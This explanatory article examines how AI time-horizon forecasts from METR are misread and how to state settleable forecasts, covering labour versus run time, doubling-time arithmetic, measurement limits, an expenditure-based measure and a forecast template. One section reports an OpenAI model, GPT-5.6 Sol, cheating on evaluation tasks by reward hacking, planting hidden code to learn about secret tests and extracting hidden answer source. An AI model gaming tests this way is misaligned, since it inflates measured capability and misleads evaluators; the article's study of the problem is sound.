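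The newsletter Faster, Please! describes the result for Claude Mythos Preview as "a new autonomy record", but later explains correctly that the model completed some tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours. Someone who reads only the opening could easily conclude that the model had worked alone for longer than any earlier model.

Company announcements make it easier to confuse run time with human labour. The 30 hours Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 were run time, whereas the "weeks" it forecast for 2027 are human labour. A reader who compares the two figures directly will conclude that run time grows from 30 hours to weeks in two years, which neither statement supports.

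Summaries can also leave out human help. Jungco opens her article on OpenAI's intern by reporting that agents can now handle well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but she omits "under human direction". Without those words, the definition sounds like a claim about agents working alone, which OpenAI didn't make.

Other readers get the quantity right but extend it to all kinds of work. After the Mythos Preview result, the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that METR's graph doesn't show that the model can do most things people can do in 16 hours, such as watching a new two-hour film and discussing the plot sensibly. According to the author's note for METR, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

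These misreadings matter beyond AI research because, as The Indian Express reports, Wall Street investors study the chart closely for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or fading. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review wrote in November 2026 that people had often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures are complex, and that the central question was how far progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to other work.

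METR's new tests give a first indication for one such kind of work, designing AI evaluations. METR rated the newest models' designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, though its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like this to remain hard to establish.

A description of a horizon can be both short and correct. Lee writes that METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6 can complete tasks that "would take a human programmer 12 hours", which makes clear that the hours are the programmer's, not the model's. Adding "about half the time" and "without help" would answer two more of the questions in the table.

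## How to convert a multi-day forecast and write one that can be settled

The forecast "agents will do three-day tasks" could mean three working days, which are 24 labour hours, or three elapsed days, which are 72 hours. A reader first has to find out which the writer means, and then whose time the days measure. The second answer can change the figure even more than the first.

| What the three days count | Hours | Matching baseline time | Matching staff time |
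|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline time | 24 labour hours | 24 hours | 1.3 to 4.8 hours with a constant multiplier, 15 hours with onboarding |
| Staff time | 24 labour hours | 120 to 432 hours with a constant multiplier, 33 hours with onboarding | 24 hours |
| Agent run time | 72 elapsed hours | no fixed conversion | no fixed conversion |

The multiplier comes from four small jobs at METR, on which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The onboarding figures reuse the assumption from the earlier invented example that a newcomer needs 9 hours to learn the project and then works at a maintainer's speed.

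If the three days are staff time, the two assumptions give task lengths of 33 and 432 baseline hours. A contractor would take about four working days to do the first task and almost 11 working weeks to do the second.

Converting calendar duration to labour hours also requires an assumption about how many focused hours a person works each day and how much time is spent waiting. At 4 focused hours a day with no waiting, a three-day project takes 12 labour hours, half the 24 usually meant by "three working days".

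### How far a misreading moves the date

A wrong reading of the hours also gives a wrong date. Suppose the time horizon is H₀ hours today and doubles every D months. After t months it is

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/D)

It reaches a target of T hours when t = D · log₂(T/H₀). If the target is really k times as long, it takes D · log₂(kT/H₀) months. Subtracting the first time from the second gives

date shift = D · log₂ k

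H₀ and T cancel out, so a given misreading moves the date by the same number of months whether the task takes three hours or three months.

| Misreading factor k | Shift if D = 3.6 months | Shift if D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 5 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 18 | 15 months | 29 months |

The 3.6-month doubling time comes from press reports on METR's newest task suite, TH2, and the 7-month doubling time comes from METR's 2025 paper. Mistaking three working days for 72 hours of labour introduces an error of a factor of 3. Mistaking baseline time for staff time introduces errors of factors of 5 and 18, if the multiplier between them is constant.

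For example, Cotra's starting point for 2026 is a horizon of 5 hours at the beginning of January. Reaching 24 baseline hours takes 2.3 doublings, or until late April 2027 at 7 months each. A reader who thinks the 24 hours are staff time would expect agents to do a maintainer's three-day jobs by then, but applying the multiplier moves that date to between September 2028 and October 2029. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon reaches 24 baseline hours in September 2026, and the date for a maintainer's three-day jobs falls between May and December 2027.

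### What breaks the formula

The formula assumes a steady doubling time, but people disagree about whether it will shorten or lengthen. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the TH1.1 results, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with roughly threefold before 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing spending.

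METR's November report on Anthropic, however, found development there very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If time horizons sped up as much, every shift in the table would halve.

The choice of past period to extrapolate from affects a forecast as much as any future change. Cotra later calculated what a 5-hour horizon would grow to by the end of 2026 under three measured trends. It would reach about 16 hours on the trend since 2019, about 43 on the trend since 2024, and 54 on the trend for 2025 alone. The horizon would therefore fall short of a 24-hour forecast on the first trend and easily exceed it on the other two.

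The formula also needs k to be constant. If onboarding adds 9 hours, 24 staff hours match 33 baseline hours, so k is only 1.4. The date then moves by less than two months at D = 3.6 and by about three at D = 7, compared with 15 and 29 months when k is 18. For multi-day work, the disagreement about onboarding therefore affects the date more than the disagreement about the doubling time does.

A change of success rate can be converted like any other factor as long as the horizons at both rates grow equally fast. 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, so they reach a given length 8 or 16 months later, depending on the doubling time. METR considers the two trends very similar and expects horizons at even higher success rates to follow them.

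In OpenAI's record of its researchers' tasks, however, the 50% and 80% horizons grew at different rates. By the rough conversion in the section on workplace records, the 50% horizon doubled every 5 months and the 80% horizon every 19 months. If those trends continued, 24-hour tasks would be 17 months away at 50% success and about ten years away at 80%. With a single doubling time of 5 months, the formula would have put the two dates only 15 months apart. Two data points per trend are too few to support a ten-year forecast, but they show how much the dates depend on the assumption that both horizons grow at the same rate.

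Misreadings can also combine, and then their factors multiply and their shifts add up. Someone who takes a 50% forecast in baseline time for an 80% forecast in staff time is wrong by a factor of at least 25. That is a shift of 17 months at the faster rate, or almost four years at the slower rate with an 18-fold gap.

The baseline times are not accurate enough to support a forecast that names a particular month. If the long tasks' times are all wrong by a factor of 2.3, the typical spread between people on one task, the forecast date moves by more than 4 months when the doubling time D is 3.6 months, and by more than 8 when D is 7.

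### Why a three-day forecast is hard to settle

Since May 2026, METR's chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite, TH1.1. A 24-hour target is 50% above that limit. Lee explains that METR estimates a model's ability by finding tasks it can solve and tasks it can't, and that recent models have solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR (2026) reports that most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took contractors 8 hours or less.

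In an informal poll in late 2025, about a dozen METR staff gave, on average, a 68% chance that the best 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. But they put the chance that METR would still be able to report a comparable figure at only around 60%, because its task suite had too few tasks longer than 8 hours.

METR published a longer suite, TH2, in November 2026, so a forecast made in January about "METR's time horizon" can be settled only if the forecaster accepts a different set of tasks. Kinniment and colleagues note in the title of their update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A forecast about growth can also be hard to settle because an old model may have no estimate on the new suite. When METR moved to TH1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. Some of the rest were no longer in service,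 and others, such as GPT-3, would have needed major changes to their scaffolds.

Published values can also change after a forecast seems settled. According to Cotra, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours on 20 February 2026, then cut this to about 12 hours on 3 March after fixing a modelling error. A forecast of "at least 13 hours" would have come true and then become false within two weeks.

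The lack of a METR measurement doesn't show whether a model has reached the forecast horizon. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, because it skips some releases and can take a long time to publish a measurement. The August 2026 version of its page still had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A forecaster should therefore say whether the deadline applies to the model's release or to METR's publication, which may come months later.

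### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on TH1.1 and got three very different results from the same runs. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts reward hacking and using forbidden methods as cheating. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

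| How METR scores the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Has the model reached 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given | Yes |

None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, so scoring the attempt as a failure can make the horizon too short. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

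The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three values come from the same runs of the same model. By the date-shift formula, that ratio corresponds to more than 16 months of progress at D = 3.6 and more than 32 months at D = 7. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

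A forecast is also hard to settle when its target falls inside the interval. Under the standard rule, the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, so the data are consistent with both a yes and a no for a 24-hour target. A forecaster can avoid this dispute by specifying that the published point estimate decides the outcome, or can set a stricter test by requiring the lower limit to exceed the target.

Cheating rates may also depend on the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks, so another tester could get a different answer. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish this evaluation, because it had received confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but a forecast that relies on such reports should allow for the possibility that one is never published.

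### Long tasks that a team could split

Better tests wouldn't remove every difficulty, because longer software jobs are easier to divide. In one of Cotra's examples, a simple browser game takes a day to build and is hard to divide because its rules, graphics and controls all affect one another. In a month-long job on an online shop, one person can build the checkout while another builds the inventory page.

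METR's tasks ranged from one second to perhaps 20 hours, and a large team would have taken about as long on them as one person. Cotra expects the two times to differ on longer tasks, and she wonders whether the idea of a time horizon starts to break down at several weeks of work.

A hypothetical job has ten parts of 10 hours each, followed by 20 hours of fitting them together. One person needs 120 hours and a team of ten needs 30. If the team's time is the better guide to difficulty, the label "120 hours" is four times too high, and agents should manage the job two doublings earlier than 120 hours would imply. Forecasts beyond about 100 hours therefore need a rule on dividing the work. Without one, a supporter can pick a large job that splits easily, such as the port of Bun, and a sceptic can pick a single difficult debugging task.

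### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure in dollars instead of hours. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement on the same problem. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

If A(x) is the agent's improvement in per cent after spending x dollars, and a human needs c dollars for each 1%, the expenditure horizon is the budget x* at which

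A(x*) = x*/c

The curves cross because agents make quick gains at first and then run out of ideas sooner than people do. Running the agent a second time doesn't double the gain, because the second run mostly finds the same kinds of improvement. METR lists two advantages over the time horizon. The score is continuous, so partial progress counts, and the budget is explicit, while a time horizon doesn't specify how much the agent may spend on tokens and experiments.

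METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun. The contest's rules fix the hardware (eight H100 graphics processors) and the quality the trained model must reach, but contestants can change almost anything else. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes.

METR based the human cost on an estimate of about 16 labour hours per 1% speed-up. The two contributors it interviewed estimated that six records took an average of 24 hours each. Those records cut training time by 9.8% in total, which works out to about 14 hours per 1%. Claude Opus 4.6's estimates came to 10 hours per 1%, but METR multiplied them by 1.58 because they had been too low for those six records. The model's figure therefore agrees with the contributors' partly because METR corrected it. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

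Even that may be too low, because one contributor reported spending about 500 further hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that is about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 that METR counted.

Six AI models then worked alone from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. A run could cost up to $10,000 and take up to five days, with 32 processors available throughout. METR re-ran every solution reported as an improvement more than 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models' horizons ranged from $600 to $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest.

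At METR's wage, three working days cost $3,600. The best agent's $3,300 would pay for 22 hours of labour, just short of a "three-day" result. METR calls this conversion somewhat awkward because experiments, not labour, made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

The human cost affects the result strongly.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
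| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes Claude Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and the lowest assumption reverses the order of the two models. A time horizon is less sensitive, since a tenfold change in every baseline time would change it only tenfold. The $14,400 is also more than METR let any run spend, so it must depend on an assumption about what further spending would have achieved.

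These values also include work the project might not accept. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to merge, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He would have rejected some changes as too closely fitted to the contest's exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached that target.

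Redwood Research reports lower agent costs than the low horizons suggest, but for different work. It found that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a human would cost. If a human costs $150 an hour, an agent would complete a 24-hour task for about $108 instead of $3,600. That figure applies to tasks a model can complete, whereas NanoGPT's contestants had already found most of the easy improvements, and each new idea needs expensive experiments.

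This measure appeals to forecasters mainly because they can check the speed-up by timing it. They can settle a forecast such as "An agent will reach an expenditure horizon of $10,000 on NanoGPT, at $2,500 per 1%" without deciding what counts as a three-day task. However, the measure covers only agents working alone on problems with a numerical score. It also stops working if agents improve so much that their returns no longer fall off faster than people's, because the two curves may then never cross.

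### A template for forecasts

A forecast that two people with opposite expectations could settle has to fix seven things.

| Part | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Baseline time, staff time, calendar duration or agent run time, with the number of hours |
| People timed | Newcomers or staff, their skill, and whether anyone timed them or only estimated |
| Success rate | The share of tasks, and who or what decides that one has succeeded |
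| Human help | The interventions allowed, and whether automatic prompts count as interventions |
| Work | The kind of task, whether agents may split it up, and how much they may spend |
| Evidence | The publisher and task suite, the rule for cheating, and what happens if no result appears |
| Date | A day, and whether it applies to the model's release or to publication of the result |

The forecaster's probability belongs next to these, since "will" can mean anything from slightly likely to certain.

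The sentence "agents will do three-day tasks by the end of 2027" leaves six of the seven parts open. Here are three ways to complete it:

1. On 31 December 2027, METR's website will show a point estimate of at least 24 hours for the 80% time horizon of a public model on TH2 or its successor. The hours are METR's baseline times for its software tasks, with no human help and with cheating scored as failure. If METR no longer publishes 80% horizons, the forecast is void.
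2. By 31 December 2027, a software company will report that an agent completed at least 25 of 50 programming tasks, each of which the project's maintainers expected to take them 20 to 28 working hours. The maintainers choose the tasks in advance and check their estimates by timing themselves on ten similar ones. The agent gets one attempt per task and no human help, and succeeds only if the maintainers would merge its work unchanged. If no company runs such a test, the forecast fails.
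3. By 31 December 2027, a company or outside tester will publish the complete record of one agent working on one software task for 72 elapsed hours without a message from a person. One such run is enough if an independent maintainer accepts the result. Automatic prompts and waiting for the agent's own programs are allowed, but subagents are not.

The first forecast uses 80% success because models may have already reached 24 hours at 50%: press reports put the best ones at about a working week on TH2. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 4 hours, and reaching 24 hours would take 2.6 doublings, or 9 to 18 months at the two rates used here. The forecast should therefore come true at either rate, if TH2 gives similar values to TH1.1.

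The second is much less certain, since 24 staff hours could correspond to 33 baseline hours or more than 400, and maintainers reject much work that passes automatic tests. Luck also affects the result of a 50-task test. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would usually pass between about 18 and 32 tasks, so a score of 24 or 26 is weak evidence of whether an agent's true rate is above or below 50%.

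The third forecast could fail if agents work quickly. METR's NanoGPT runs could last up to five days, with software that prompted the agents to continue because they often stopped early. But an agent that finishes a contractor's three-day task in six hours does not need to run for 72. If models become faster and better at benchmark tasks but still ignore a project's conventions, the first forecast will come true and the other two will fail. If a slow agent spends three days on a job that the project's maintainer could do in an afternoon, only the third will come true.
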